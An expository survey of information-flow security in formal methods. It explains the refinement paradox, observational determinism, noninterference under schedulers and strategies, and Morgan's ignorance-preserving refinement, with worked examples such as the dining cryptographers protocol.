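Strict definitions cause the most difficulty in concurrent programs, where several threads run at the same time, in an order that most languages leave to the scheduler. Zdancewic and Myers (2003), in *Observational Determinism for Concurrent Program Security*, use the term "refinement attack" for a leak that results from how such choices are made.

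Suppose three threads run in parallel. One sets the public variable lo to true, another sets it to false, and the third copies the secret hi into it. The last assignment determines the final value of lo. Both values are possible whatever hi is, so the program satisfies possibilistic noninterference if Low sees only the final value. But if the scheduler tends to run the copying thread last, lo usually ends up equal to hi. Even if all orders are equally likely, lo equals hi two times out of three, because one of the two constant assignments also writes the value of hi.

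Zdancewic and Myers point out that a program may leak a secret that it doesn't mention. Suppose a program consists only of the two threads that set lo to true and to false. The code for one of these assignments might share a line of the processor's cache with data that another program uses. If that other program accesses the data only when the secret has certain values, it can affect which assignment comes last, and so the final value of lo.

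Their definition follows earlier proposals by McLean and Roscoe. If Low cannot distinguish two starting states, then all runs from those states must look the same to Low, including different runs from the same state. The three-thread and two-thread programs both fail because lo can end with different values.

If Low could observe the exact order of all steps, this definition would forbid almost all concurrency. Zdancewic and Myers avoid this by requiring programs to be free of races. If two threads use the same memory location and at least one writes to it, the program must fix the order of those accesses. Low then observes the sequence of values at each location separately. Two threads may write to different public variables in any order, because code could detect the order only through a race. The scheduler can therefore remain nondeterministic while the results Low sees are fixed.

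Zdancewic and Myers designed a small programming language to show that this approach is workable. Its type system tracks the flow of secret data, and a separate analysis rules out races. Threads cannot communicate through shared variables without coordination, so they send each other messages. The language rejects programs that other secure languages allow, because those programs are vulnerable to refinement attacks. Zdancewic and Myers regard the ban on races as a small loss, since most races are bugs.

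Zdancewic and Myers keep the language usable partly by allowing some leaks. A program may set lo to true, wait for a while if hi is true, and then set lo to false. Someone who timed the program could learn the secret, but the definition accepts it because lo always takes the same sequence of values. A program may also reveal one bit by failing to terminate for certain secrets. Zdancewic and Myers class timing and termination as external observations, distinct from the internal observations that other programs on the same system make.

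In an internal leak, one thread might change a shared variable from true to false, either at once or after a delay, depending on the secret. Another thread waits for less time than that delay and then copies the variable into lo, so lo usually ends up with the value of the secret. The ban on races excludes this program. Internal channels can often carry more data than external ones, so it makes sense to deal with them first. But the protection depends on checking every program before it runs on the system, and hiding running times requires other methods, such as padding the total time.

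Clarkson and Schneider see reasons to allow some variation that Low can observe. Such variation is harmless if it comes from a scheduler that secrets cannot influence, and it is useful when it stands for unknown probabilities. Observational determinism forbids it in both cases, because nothing in a set of traces guarantees that an open choice will remain independent of the secret.

### Requiring every refinement to be secure

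Any definition of security D can be made refinement-closed, without requiring determinism, by counting a system as secure only if all its refinements satisfy D. The new definition is refinement-closed because a refinement of a refinement of a system S is also a refinement of S. It is also the most permissive refinement-closed definition that is at least as strict as D. If S satisfies another such definition, then so does every refinement of S. Those refinements therefore all satisfy D, which means S satisfies the new definition too.

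For programs that give all their output at the end, applying this method to possibilistic noninterference leads back to observational determinism if there are at least two secrets. But the method gives a better answer for P3, which it counts as secure. High does nothing in any refinement of P3, so no refinement can reveal anything about High.

The results are less satisfactory for systems with several parts. Lowe's process

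P4 = h → STOP ||| (l → STOP ⊓ l′ → STOP)

consists of a High part on the left and a Low part on the right. The symbol ||| means that they run side by side without communicating. The table compares three definitions with Lowe's own judgement of each process:

| Process | Failures-invariance | Determinism of Low's view | Failures-invariance of every refinement | Lowe's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
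| P1 | insecure | insecure | insecure | insecure |
| P2 | secure | secure | secure | secure |
| Q1 | secure | insecure | insecure | insecure |
| LEAK ⊓ CHAOS | secure | insecure | insecure | insecure |
| P3 | secure | insecure | secure | secure |
| P4 | secure | insecure | insecure | secure, if built from two separate parts |

The verdict on P4 follows from one of its refinements, (h → l → STOP) □ (l′ → h → STOP). In this process, Low can perform l after High has acted, but only l′ before that. Each of its traces and failures is also a trace or failure of P4, so it is a correct refinement, but it leaks. A developer who built the High and Low parts separately could never produce it, because the Low part would have to allow or refuse l depending on an event it cannot detect.

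Murray and Lowe raise this objection in general terms in *On Refinement-Closed Security Properties and Nondeterministic Compositions*. Suppose a system consists of two parts, A and B. Combining a refinement of A with a refinement of B gives a refinement of the whole system, but the whole system may also have refinements that no such combination can produce. A definition that considers every refinement of the whole system can therefore report a leak that no possible implementation has.

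The problem matters most when a trusted part has to work among hostile ones. Murray (2010), in *Analysing the Security Properties of Object-Capability Patterns*, analyses a data diode, a component that lets Low send data to High but must prevent High from sending anything back. The designers control only the diode, so the model allows High and Low to behave in any way, which leaves many choices open in the Low part. Some refinements of the whole system settle those choices according to what High has done, even though no message passes from High to Low. A test that considers all refinements can then fail the system even if the diode works perfectly.

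A diode can also have a real leak. Murray considers one that stores a single item, deletes it when High reads it, and accepts a new item from Low only when empty. High can therefore signal to Low by reading the item or leaving it there, because Low sees whether the diode accepts the next one. A useful test has to detect this leak without treating Low's independent choices as leaks.

Murray and Lowe solve this by weakening the refinement-closed definition, which detects a leak by comparing two behaviours of the system. Their version excludes pairs of behaviours that are inconsistent, meaning that they come from incompatible refinements of the same part. In the leaky refinement of P4, the Low part performs l in one behaviour and refuses it at the same point in the other. No single way of settling its choice in advance allows both, so the comparison doesn't count as evidence of a leak. They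 also adapted existing automated tests to check the weaker condition, and Murray applied the method using FDR, a program that checks refinement between CSP processes.

The weaker condition is reliable only if the parts of a system influence one another solely through the interactions in the model. Murray states this assumption and considers it necessary for a sensible analysis of such systems. The shared cache in Zdancewic and Myers's example violates it, because one program can affect how the other's open choice is settled even though the two exchange no messages. If the parts of a system share hardware in this way, a pair of behaviours that the weaker condition ignores as inconsistent may be a real leak.

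## Does it matter who settles the open choices, and what they can see?

Murray and Lowe's weaker condition does not count a leak if it would require one part of a system to react to events it cannot detect. This suggests a more general claim, that an open choice is harmless if whoever settles it cannot see the secret. Suppose a receptionist in the hypothetical clinic picks a room for each patient and knows nothing about anyone's test results. The room numbers reveal nothing about the results, but the system fails observational determinism because the numbers vary.

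For programs that give all their output at the end, a small addition to the earlier notation makes the claim precise. Let r be one complete way of settling the open choices, and let f(h, l, r) be Low's output for the secret h, Low's input l and the choices r. Three definitions of security then differ only in how they treat r:

| Definition | Requirement for all secrets h and h′ and every Low input l |
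|---|---|
| Possibilistic noninterference | for every r there is some r′ with f(h, l, r) = f(h′, l, r′) |
| Noninterference for each way of settling the choices | f(h, l, r) = f(h′, l, r) for every r |
| Observational determinism | f(h, l, r) = f(h′, l, r′) for every r and r′ |

The definition in the middle row lets the output vary with r but not with h. It protects the secret even if Low knows r, as long as the resolver picked r without knowing h. A resolver who knew h could pick a different r for each secret, and Low could then learn h from the variation.

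Many systems also exchange messages with their users while they run. High may then see how the system has settled some of its choices and react, so an analysis must consider what High can see as well as what the resolver can see.

### Spies and moles

Lowe credits Roscoe with distinguishing two threats. Low may be a spy, who tries to find out what High is doing without High's knowledge. Or High may be a "mole", who wants to pass information to Low and may have agreed on a code beforehand. A mole may also be a Trojan horse, a malicious program that Low has placed on High's side. *Information Flow in Systems with Schedulers* (van der Meyden and Zhang, 2013) considers such attacks. Unlike a spy, who must rely on whatever High happens to do, a mole can choose actions for their effect on Low.

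In 1990, Wittbold and Johnson published a system that is safe from spies by the usual test but useful to a mole. In Lowe's version, the system holds two key bits, k₁ and k₂, whose values are open choices. High can do one of two things:

- If High enters the query q, High receives k₁ and Low receives k₂. The system then picks a new k₂.
- If High enters a bit x, Low receives x ⊕ k₁. The system then picks new values for both keys.

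The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", which gives 0 if two bits are equal and 1 if they differ.

The usual test was Sutherland's nondeducibility, which requires every possible sequence of High inputs to be compatible with every possible sequence of Low observations. The system passes because, whatever High enters, some choice of keys would produce the output Low sees. If High enters q, k₂ could have been either bit. If High enters x and Low receives v, k₁ could have been x ⊕ v.

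A mole can nevertheless send Low any bit b. High enters q to learn k₁, and Low ignores the bit that arrives. High then enters k₁ ⊕ b, so Low receives (k₁ ⊕ b) ⊕ k₁ = b:

| Bit b that High wants to send | Key k₁ that High receives | Bit that High enters | Bit that Low receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

High can repeat this as often as necessary, sending one bit with every two inputs.

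Nondeducibility misses the leak because it covers what High enters but not what High receives. Suppose Low receives a 1 and wonders whether High was sending a 0. Under the test, Low can't rule out that High entered 1, since k₁ might have been 0. That run is possible, but a mole sending a 0 wouldn't produce it, because on seeing that k₁ was 0 the mole would have entered 0.

In this example, the program never acquires the secret b, either as an initial value or as an input from High, as O'Neill, Clarkson and Chong point out in *Information-Flow Security for Interactive Programs*. The rule by which High chooses inputs is what needs protection. Wittbold and Johnson call this rule a strategy, a function from the outputs High has seen to High's next input. Their stronger test, nondeducibility on strategies, requires everything Low might observe to be compatible with every High strategy. A fixed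 sequence of inputs is a strategy that ignores all outputs, so the older test covers only moles who ignore what they see. The key system fails the stronger test, because Low never receives a 1 as the second bit if High's strategy is to send a 0.

The example also shows that the claim about resolvers needs a qualification, because the system leaks even though whatever picks k₁ has no access to b. O'Neill and colleagues show that their version of the program leaks even when a fair coin toss picks the key, but that the leak disappears if the program no longer shows High the key. A choice made without knowledge of the secret can hide what High does only if High can't see the outcome in time to compensate for it.

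### Counting only the choices that High can influence

Lowe mostly considers moles, and asks whether High's actions can change what Low is able to do. The sets of traces and failures in the standard models of CSP don't contain enough information to answer this. The process Q1, which has a leaking refinement, has the same traces and failures as

Q2 = (h → l → STOP □ l → STOP) ⊓ h → STOP.

But Q2 has only one open choice about l, while Q1 has two. The system makes Q2's choice before High can act, and High can't change it afterwards, so Lowe considers Q2 secure.

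Lowe's solution is a more detailed model that attaches a marker to every step a process can take. If the process can settle the same open choice at several points, such as before or after High acts, the alternatives have the same markers at each point. A "demon", which is a fixed ranking of all the markers, then settles the choices, and the process takes the highest-ranked of the competing alternatives. The demon therefore can't settle one choice differently depending on what High has done, though it can settle two separate choices differently.

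In P4, the process made of separate High and Low parts, Low's choice between l and l′ has the same markers before and after h. Each demon must therefore settle it the same way in both cases, so P4 is secure. In Q1, the choices before and after h have different markers, so some demon allows l after h and forbids it otherwise.

The formal definition compares Low's view just before and just after each High event. Suppose a process can reach a state Q and move from there to Q′ when High performs h. With all further High events blocked, the process must satisfy, for every demon d,

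failures of Q under d = failures of Q′ under d.

This definition adapts Forster's local noninterference by adding the demon, which corresponds to r in the table of definitions. A process is insecure if even one demon makes the two sides differ.

Lowe proves that every process that passes Roscoe's determinism test also passes this one. The reverse is false, since P3, P4 and Q2 pass Lowe's test but fail Roscoe's. A process always passes Lowe's test if High or Low has no events, or if it consists of a High part and a Low part that don't communicate. Connecting another process to High's side can't make a secure process insecure if the added process uses only High events and can't take internal steps forever. Developers therefore don't need to know how a particular mole will behave.

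The extra precision makes the model more complicated, and Lowe had no algorithm for the new test, whereas the program FDR could already check determinism automatically. Two secure processes may also become insecure when they run side by side. In Lowe's example, one process lets Low perform l₁ whether or not High performs h. The other offers Low l₂ for a while, then withdraws it and offers l₃. Suppose l₁ becomes available before l₂ disappears if High does nothing, but only after it disappears if High performs h. Low can then perform l₁ followed by l₂ only if High has not performed h. This is a plausible timing leak, and the test correctly reports it when applied to the combined processes, but checking each process separately would not have found it.

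To Lowe's surprise, the refinement paradox also still occurs in the new model. In his example, Low performs l₀ and then either l₁ or l₂, and in the specification only timeouts determine which. In one implementation, Low can perform l₁ after l₀ unless High performs h first, in which case only l₂ is available. High can therefore signal to Low. Yet for every demon that settles the implementation's choices, some demon gives the specification the same traces and failures, so the implementation counts as a refinement. Lowe notes that the implementation's insecure state matches no state of the specification, and suggests that a refinement relation that compared states might exclude this implementation. He leaves open whether this would remove the paradox.

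### Choices made before the program runs

O'Neill and colleagues apply strategies to ordinary programs that read inputs and send outputs as they run, such as web servers. Like Zdancewic and Myers, they want to rule out refinement attacks, but they don't want to forbid all variation that Low can observe. One of their example programs reads x from High and then sends Low either 0 or 1.

Strategies determine what the users enter, and a separate "refiner" settles the program's own choices. The simplest refiner would be an infinite list of bits, written before the program starts. At each open choice between two commands, the program takes the next bit and runs the left-hand command for 0 or the right-hand command for 1.

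Surprisingly, a single list can cause a leak even if its author knows nothing about the secret. Suppose High enters a bit x. If x is 0, the program makes an open choice between two commands that both do nothing. It then makes another open choice and sends Low either 0 or 1. If the list starts with 1, 0, the program behaves as follows:

| High enters | Bit used for the choice that does nothing | Bit used for the output | Low receives |
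|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | none | 1 | 1 |

The secret determines how many bits the program has already used, and so which bit settles the choice that Low sees. O'Neill and colleagues prevent this by marking each choice as High or Low and keeping a separate list of bits for each kind. In practice, a program could use two independent streams of random numbers.

O'Neill and colleagues' definition, noninterference under refinement, requires that for every refiner, changing High's strategy does not change what Low can observe. This extends the middle row of the table of definitions to interactive programs. The program that reads x and sends Low 0 or 1 satisfies the definition if the choice is marked Low. Observational determinism would reject that program because Low may see different results in different runs. O'Neill and colleagues also show that a type system can enforce their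 definition, adapting one that Volpano, Smith and Irvine had designed for programs without interaction. The type system is conservative. For example, it forbids any loop whose condition depends on secret data.

The definition offers less protection than its name suggests. A refiner can represent only choices that could have been made before the program started, not choices that depend on the current values of variables. It therefore cannot represent a developer replacing "send 0 or 1" with "send x". If x is a bit, the new program is a correct refinement by trace inclusion, but it leaks, even though the original satisfies the definition. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge this restriction to compile-time choices and leave more flexible ones to future work.

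### When a scheduler decides whose turn it is

Van der Meyden and Zhang study systems in which High, Low and the system itself take turns on a shared clock. A scheduler decides whose turn is next, and whoever has the turn chooses an action. One scheduler refines another if, at every point, it allows only turns that the other also allows.

They concentrate on "H-oblivious" schedulers, whose decisions may depend on when High has acted but not on which actions High chose. Such a scheduler has no access to the secret, so one might expect that refining it could never cause a leak. One of the machines that van der Meyden and Zhang describe shows that it can. High and the system take the first two turns in either order, and High performs h or h′. Low doesn't see the order, but then sees a number:

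| Order of the first two turns | Number if High performs h | Number if High performs h′ |
|---|---|---|
| High, then the system | 0 | 1 |
| The system, then High | 1 | 0 |

Both numbers are possible for both actions, so Low can't tell what High did. If a developer refines the scheduler so that High always goes first, a 1 means that High performed h′, even though the scheduler still has no information about High's choice of action. The order of turns works like the key in Wittbold and Johnson's system, so anyone who knows the order can work out High's action from the number. The leak was already in the machine, and the refinement only removed the uncertainty that had concealed it.

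Van der Meyden and Zhang compare five definitions based on what Low sees during a run, three suited to spies and two to moles. Only one of each kind still holds after every H-oblivious refinement of the scheduler, namely the one that requires security even if Low learns the order of turns. For each run and each alternative High might have chosen, these two definitions require another run that looks the same to Low *and has the same order of turns*. An H-oblivious scheduler allows both runs or neither, so such a refinement can't remove one and keep the other.

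This protection covers changes to the scheduler but not to the machine. In another of their examples, an action by Low puts the machine into one of two hidden states, and High then performs h or h′. In one state, h′ makes Low's display show 1, and in the other, h does. If a developer removes one of the states from the design, Low can work out High's action from the display, even though the order of turns hasn't changed.

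A scheduler can also make an insecure machine safe. Suppose High and Low share a buffer that holds one message, and the system empties the buffer on each of its turns. If High writes to the buffer and Low has the next turn, Low's attempt to write fails, which reveals that High has written. If the system has a turn after each user's turn, the buffer is empty whenever Low tries to write, and the leak disappears. Any H-oblivious refinement of this schedule is also secure.

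Van der Meyden and Zhang prove that developers who don't know which scheduler their system will run under need only one test. They define a "chaos scheduler" that allows High, Low or the system to take any turn. Under each of the five definitions, a machine is secure with this scheduler exactly when it is secure with every H-oblivious scheduler. They prove a similar result for a stricter definition, which compares the machine's states, and use it to verify a file store that High and Low share. The store handles any waiting request from Low before one from High, so High can't delay Low. It also prevents Low from reading High's file and High from changing Low's.

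### When a scheduler knows too much

These results assume that the scheduler is H-oblivious, but many mathematical models let the scheduler base each decision on everything that has happened so far, including secret events. Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2007), in *Making Random Choices Invisible to the Scheduler*, explain that this makes an attacker too powerful, so that even "obviously correct" protocols fail. A scheduler that knew the secret could reveal it by changing the order of messages. The paper proposes a notation that specifies what the scheduler can control, so that its decisions don't reveal the protocol's random choices.

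Lowe gives a simple example of the same problem. One process tosses a fair coin to decide whether to offer a or b, another makes an open choice between them, and the two can proceed only if they agree. If the resolver of the open choice can't see the coin, the processes agree half the time. If the resolver can see it, it can make them agree always or never. Lowe observes that in most models that combined probability with nondeterminism, the resolver had this information.

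A scheduler with too much information can also make a leaking system look secure. Alvim (2011), in *Formal Approaches to Information Hiding*, describes a system in which one component sends a secret, either a or b, over a private channel. Three others are waiting, but only one will receive it:

| Component that receives the secret | Output if the secret is a | Output if the secret is b |
|---|---|---|
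| One that always outputs a | a | a |
| One that always outputs b | b | b |
| A corrupt one that outputs what it receives | a | b |

The system passes the usual tests, which compare its possible behaviour under the two secrets, because either secret can produce either output. But suppose the secret is a and the corrupt component outputs it. If the secret were b, the scheduler could produce the same output only by choosing the component that always outputs a. The tests therefore count the system as secure only by assuming a scheduler that knows the secret and changes its choices to hide it. A scheduler that always chose the corrupt component would reveal the secret.

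Alvim calls a resolver "angelic" if it helps to protect the secret and "demonic" if it may choose the worst alternative. The remedy is to separate global from local scheduling. A global scheduler, which may be working with the attacker, decides which component acts next. It can see public actions and which components are ready to act, but not secret actions. Local schedulers settle the choices inside each component, using only what that component has done and received. Alvim's safe tests require the system to behave the same way for both secrets under the same global scheduler. The example fails this requirement because a global scheduler that chooses the corrupt component gives *a* for one secret and *b* for the other.

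This solves the problem for choices between components but not for choices within them. A local scheduler may use any secret that its own component holds, and the tests assume that it will help protect that secret. For a system with only one component, Alvim's safe version of bisimilarity, a standard test of equivalence, is the same as the ordinary version. A single clinic program that holds patients' test results and may send any patient to either room passes the test, but a developer can still refine it to send everyone with a positive result to room 2.

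In all these works, an open choice can leak a secret only if its resolver has access to the secret and Low can observe the result. Access may be indirect, as when the secret determines which bit of a shared list the program uses next. The resolver may also be High, as in Wittbold and Johnson's system, where High knows b when choosing what to enter and Low can observe the effect because High has cancelled out the key.

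Even if the condition rules out a leak through one choice, the rest of the system may still leak, because that choice may have been the only thing hiding another leak. The condition is also hard to guarantee when a developer resolves the choice, because trace inclusion doesn't limit which variables a new instruction may read.

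## Can refinement be redefined so that it preserves an observer's ignorance?

Trace inclusion allows a developer to settle an open choice with an instruction that reads the secret. Banning all such instructions would be too strict, because a program that sets v to h minus h reads the secret without revealing it. Morgan instead requires that an implementation reveal no more to Low about the hidden values than the specification might have revealed. The implementation must also still produce only results that the specification permits. Morgan calls this ignorance-preserving refinement.

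A relation that allowed no refinement at all would also preserve ignorance, but nobody could develop a program with it. Morgan therefore starts from three principles about which ordinary refinements to keep:

- Refinements that mention only visible variables all remain valid. Otherwise, a developer who changed a few lines about public data would have to search the whole program for hidden variables.
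- Refinements that depend only on the program's structure all remain valid. For example, a developer may move a statement that follows a conditional into both of its branches. Such steps have to work whatever the statements contain, because checking the inside of every statement and procedure would be impractical.
- Some refinements that mention hidden variables become invalid, namely those that reduce Low's ignorance.

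### The shadow of a hidden variable

Morgan adds a third component, H, to the visible variable v and the hidden variable h. H, which Morgan calls the shadow of h, is the set of values that h might have given what Low knows, and it always includes the actual value of h. Low knows the program text, sees v after every step and knows which steps the program has taken. The program cannot read H, which exists only for the analysis.

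Suppose Low knows only that h is 0, 1, 2 or 3, so the shadow H is {0, 1, 2, 3}. The program then sets v to the remainder when h is divided by 2. If Low sees 0, H shrinks to {0, 2}, and if Low sees 1, it shrinks to {1, 3}.

Each kind of statement has a fixed effect on the shadow. In this table, the expression E and the set S may both depend on h:

| Statement | Effect on v and h | New shadow |
|---|---|---|
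| Set v to E | v takes the value of E | the members of H for which E gives the value that Low now sees |
| Choose v from S | v takes any value in S | the members of H for which S contains the value that Low now sees |
| Set h to E | h takes the value of E | the results that E gives for the members of H |
| Choose h from S | h takes any value in S | everything that S contains for any member of H |
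| Either P or Q | the effect of whichever runs | the shadow that results from whichever runs |
| If E then P, else Q | the effect of the branch that runs | H first shrinks to the members that give E the same truth value, and the branch then changes it further |

An outcome of a program is a triple (v, h, H). The new refinement relation compares the outcomes of the specification S with those of the implementation I:

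S ⊑ I exactly when, from every starting state and for every outcome (v′, h′, H₂) of I, there is an outcome (v′, h′, H₁) of S with H₁ ⊆ H₂.

The implementation's shadow must be at least as large as a shadow that the specification could have produced with the same v and h. In the following example, h starts at 0 and Low knows only that it is 0 or 1:

| Program | Possible outcomes (v, h, H) |
|---|---|
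| Choose v from {0, 1} | (0, 0, {0, 1}) and (1, 0, {0, 1}) |
| Set v to 0 | (0, 0, {0, 1}) |
| Set v to h | (0, 0, {0}) |

"Set v to 0" refines the first program because its only outcome is also an outcome of that program. "Set v to h" gives the right values of v and h, but it is not a refinement because the first program's only matching outcome has the shadow {0, 1}, which is not contained in the shadow {0} that "Set v to h" produces. This excludes the refinement that gave the paradox its name. Replacing the first program with "Set v to h" is harmless only where Low already knows h, because the shadow then has one member from the start and cannot shrink.

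The new rule also rejects the password generator that always produces the same password. "Choose h from {0, 1}" leaves the shadow {0, 1}, while "set h to 0" leaves {0}.

Naumann and Ngo's program with one secret bit has 81 refinements by trace inclusion, of which nine are secure. If each refinement runs as a single step, the new rule accepts exactly those nine, while observational determinism accepts only four of them. Morgan proves the general result that a program that changes only v refines "choose v from T" exactly when it satisfies possibilistic noninterference. Refinement is transitive, so any further refinement of such a program also preserves possibilistic noninterference. Under the new rule, developers can keep or remove variation that Low sees, as long as they do not make it depend on the secret.

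### Why the rule compares whole outcomes

The refinement rule must compare values of h as well as v and the shadows, even though Low cannot see h. Morgan's 2009 paper shows why by placing programs inside larger ones. A simpler rule would check separately that the implementation produces only permitted values of v and that each of its shadows contains a shadow of the specification. Under that rule, "choose h from {0, 1}" would refine "set h to 0", because neither changes v and {0, 1} contains {0}. But if the next statement sets v to h, the first program can end with v = 1 and the second cannot.

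Comparing v and h separately is not enough either. Suppose two programs each choose h from {0, 1}, then the first sets v to h and the second sets v to 1 − h. In both, v and h can each be 0 or 1, and the shadow can be {0} or {1}. But if the next statement adds h to v, the first program ends with v at 0 or 2, while the second always ends with v at 1.

The last pair of programs shows that the shadow must also match. Each program can produce every combination of v and h, but the first hides h only when v is 1 and the second only when v is 0. Suppose a later statement secretly chooses h again whenever v is 0. The first program then hides h in every case, while the second still reveals it when v is 1.

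With the full rule, refining one part of a program also refines the whole, so developers can work on different parts without rechecking one another's work. Morgan also shows that the rule is no stricter than this requires, because whenever it rejects a refinement, even the simplest rule would reject that refinement in some larger program.

### Low remembers, and sees which steps run

Suppose a program sets v to h and then sets v to 0. The final value of v reveals nothing, but under Morgan's definition the program still leaks. The first statement shrinks the shadow to the actual value of h, and the second does not enlarge it. Morgan describes this as perfect recall. It may look like an arbitrary assumption about Low's memory, but it follows from the principles about which refinements to keep. Add a statement that chooses v from T, then refine the program as follows:

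1. The program sets v to h, sets v to 0, and chooses v from T.
2. Setting v to 0 has no effect if the program then gives v a new value, so the developer can delete that statement.
3. A developer can refine "choose v from T" to "do nothing", because v already has a value in T.
4. The program that remains sets v to h.

Steps 2 and 3 involve only the visible variable, so they must remain valid. The final program leaks, and refinement may not introduce a leak, so the original program must leak too.

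With perfect recall, the new rule rejects Jaeger and Hardin's example of a program that briefly writes a password into an output variable. B accepts that program as a valid refinement.

Low can still become ignorant of the *current* value of h if the program secretly chooses a new one. The shadow concerns only the current value, so "set v to h, then choose h from T" counts as secure and "set h to 0" counts as insecure. Under definitions that protect the initial value of h, the first program is insecure and the second is secure. A developer can protect an initial value in Morgan's model by leaving h unchanged and having the program use a hidden copy.

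Low also knows which steps the program takes. "Choose h from {0, 1}" is atomic (it happens in a single step), so Low learns only that h is 0 or 1. "Either set h to 0 or set h to 1" is a choice between two steps, and Low sees which one runs. Morgan compares Low to someone running the program in a debugger that shows the current line and all the visible variables, and that can pause between steps but not within them.

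This difference can decide whether a program leaks even if all the possible values are the same. In each of these programs, the first statement chooses h from {0, 1}:

| Second statement | Possible final values of v and h | Final shadow |
|---|---|---|
| Choose v from {0, 1} | all four combinations | {0, 1} |
| Choose v from {h, 1 − h} | all four combinations | {0, 1} |
| Either set v to h or set v to 1 − h | all four combinations | only the actual value of h |

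The second program reads h but reveals nothing, because both values of v are possible whatever h is. In the third, Low knows which assignment ran and can work out h from v.

The principles also imply that a program's steps are visible. Suppose a program either sets h to 0 or sets h to 1, and then either sets v to 0 or sets v to 1. A developer may copy the choice about v into both branches of the choice about h, and then resolve the copies differently, setting v to 0 where h is 0 and to 1 where h is 1. Since both changes must remain valid, the original program must already reveal h.

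For similar reasons, a conditional reveals whether its condition is true, even if both branches do nothing. This catches another of Jaeger and Hardin's examples, the login manager whose delay depends on the password, if the program selects the delay with a conditional.

A developer may replace a choice between steps with a choice inside one step, since this can only increase Low's ignorance, but may not do the reverse. The proof therefore relies on the assumption that Low cannot observe anything inside an atomic step. If a processor carries out "choose v from {h, 1 − h}" as several operations that Low can tell apart, the program may leak despite the proof.

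### Encrypting a secret without revealing it

The new rule would be of little use if it excluded every program that publishes something computed from a secret. Morgan's encryption lemma identifies one kind of publication that it allows. Suppose s is a hidden bit. A program secretly chooses another bit k as a key and publishes the message m = s ⊕ k, where ⊕ means exclusive-or. Either message is compatible with either secret:

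| Message that Low sees | Key if the secret is 0 | Key if the secret is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The shadow of s therefore stays the same. If m and k are temporary variables, the whole procedure refines the program that does nothing, so a developer can insert it anywhere.

The lemma holds for other forms of encryption under what Morgan calls the key-complete condition. Write enc(s, k) for the encryption of s with k. For all secrets s and s′ and every key k, there must be a key k′ such that

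enc(s, k) = enc(s′, k′).

Whatever message Low sees, every possible secret must have some key that would produce it. Morgan notes that this is a very strong condition, since it requires as many possible keys as messages. Ordinary addition of bits does not satisfy it. If the secret s and the key k are both 1, the message is 2, which neither key could produce if s were 0.

The program must also choose the key in one atomic step. If it ran "either set k to 0 or set k to 1", Low would know the key and could decrypt the message.

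### The dining cryptographers

Morgan tests the method on the dining cryptographers protocol, which David Chaum published in 1988. Three cryptographers have finished a meal, and the waiter says that someone has already paid. The payer is either one of them or the US National Security Agency. The cryptographers want to find out whether the agency paid, but if one of them did, the others must not learn who it was.

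Each pair of cryptographers tosses a coin that the third cannot see. Each cryptographer then announces the exclusive-or of the two coins he can see and a bit that is 1 if he paid. The exclusive-or of the three announcements is 1 exactly when one of the cryptographers paid, because each coin appears in two announcements and cancels out.

Number the cryptographers 0, 1 and 2. Let pᵢ be 1 if cryptographer i paid, and let cᵢ be the coin he cannot see. The announcements are

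s₀ = c₁ ⊕ p₀ ⊕ c₂,
s₁ = c₂ ⊕ p₁ ⊕ c₀,
s₂ = c₀ ⊕ p₂ ⊕ c₁.

Suppose cryptographer 1 paid, c₀ is 1 and the other coins are 0. The announcements are then 0, 0 and 1, and their exclusive-or is 1, so one of the three paid. Cryptographer 0 knows that he didn't pay and that c₁ and c₂ are 0. If c₀ is 1, the announcements mean that cryptographer 1 paid, but if c₀ is 0, they mean that cryptographer 2 did. Cryptographer 0 cannot see c₀, so he cannot tell which of them paid.

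The specification sets a visible variable p to p₀ ⊕ p₁ ⊕ p₂ in a single statement. Before the protocol, the waiter considers four cases possible, since either none of the three cryptographers paid or exactly one did. If p is 0, the waiter learns that none of them paid. If p is 1, the shadow still contains the other three cases, so the waiter can't tell whether any given cryptographer paid.

This specification reveals something about the secret, so it would be pointless to try to prove that the protocol reveals nothing. Morgan proves instead that it reveals no more than its specification. His derivation takes the viewpoint of cryptographer 0, who can see p, p₀, c₁ and c₂ but not p₁, p₂ or c₀:

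1. Start with the specification and put a statement that does nothing in front of it.
2. Replace that statement, using the encryption lemma, with a secret toss of c₀ followed by the announcement s₁ = c₂ ⊕ p₁ ⊕ c₀. The secret is p₁ and the key is c₀.
3. After p has its value, add the announcements s₀ = c₁ ⊕ p₀ ⊕ c₂ and s₂ = p ⊕ s₀ ⊕ s₁. Cryptographer 0 could calculate both from what he already sees, so they reveal nothing more to him.
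4. Rewrite s₂ as c₀ ⊕ p₂ ⊕ c₁, which has the same value because every other bit cancels out.
5. Move the announcements before the calculation of p, and calculate p as s₀ ⊕ s₁ ⊕ s₂.

The derivation of the protocol relies mainly on the encryption lemma, and the other steps are rearrangements and Boolean algebra. A developer who works this way needs no separate security proof for the finished protocol.

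Replacing exclusive-or with ordinary addition and subtraction gives a version that seems equally good. Each coin is still 0 or 1, and the announcements are

s₀ = c₁ + p₀ − c₂,
s₁ = c₂ + p₁ − c₀,
s₂ = c₀ + p₂ − c₁.

The coins still cancel out, so the sum modulo 2 is the correct p, and this version is a valid refinement under trace inclusion. But if c₂ and p₁ are 1 and c₀ is 0, then s₁ is 2. The coins alone can contribute at most 1 to s₁, so anyone who hears a 2 knows that cryptographer 1 paid. Similarly, anyone who announces −1 did not pay.

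Cryptographer 0 is even better placed to find out, because he knows c₂ and can subtract it from s₁ to get p₁ − c₀. If cryptographer 1 paid and c₀ is 0, the difference is 1, which is impossible if cryptographer 1 didn't pay. This version is not an ignorance-preserving refinement, because it shrinks the shadow further than the specification allows.

### Several observers and loops

Morgan's 2006 model has a single observer and does not cover loops, concurrency or probability. The shadow does not record how likely each of its members is, so a coin that almost always lands on heads has the same shadow as a fair one.

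*Compositional refinement in agent-based security protocols* (McIver and Morgan, 2011) extends the model to several observers and to loops. Each variable has a list of the agents who can see it. To check a refinement from one agent's viewpoint, developers treat the variables the agent can see as visible and all others as hidden. The refinement must hold from every agent's viewpoint, which prevents the problem Jacob found, where a repair for one observer creates a leak to another.

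The check must also include an extra "agent X", who sees only the variables that are visible to everyone. Suppose only agents A and B can see a variable, and a developer adds a statement that publishes its value. Neither A nor B learns anything new, so the change looks harmless to both, but an outsider learns the value. Agent X represents any outsiders who may be present when the program later becomes part of a larger one.

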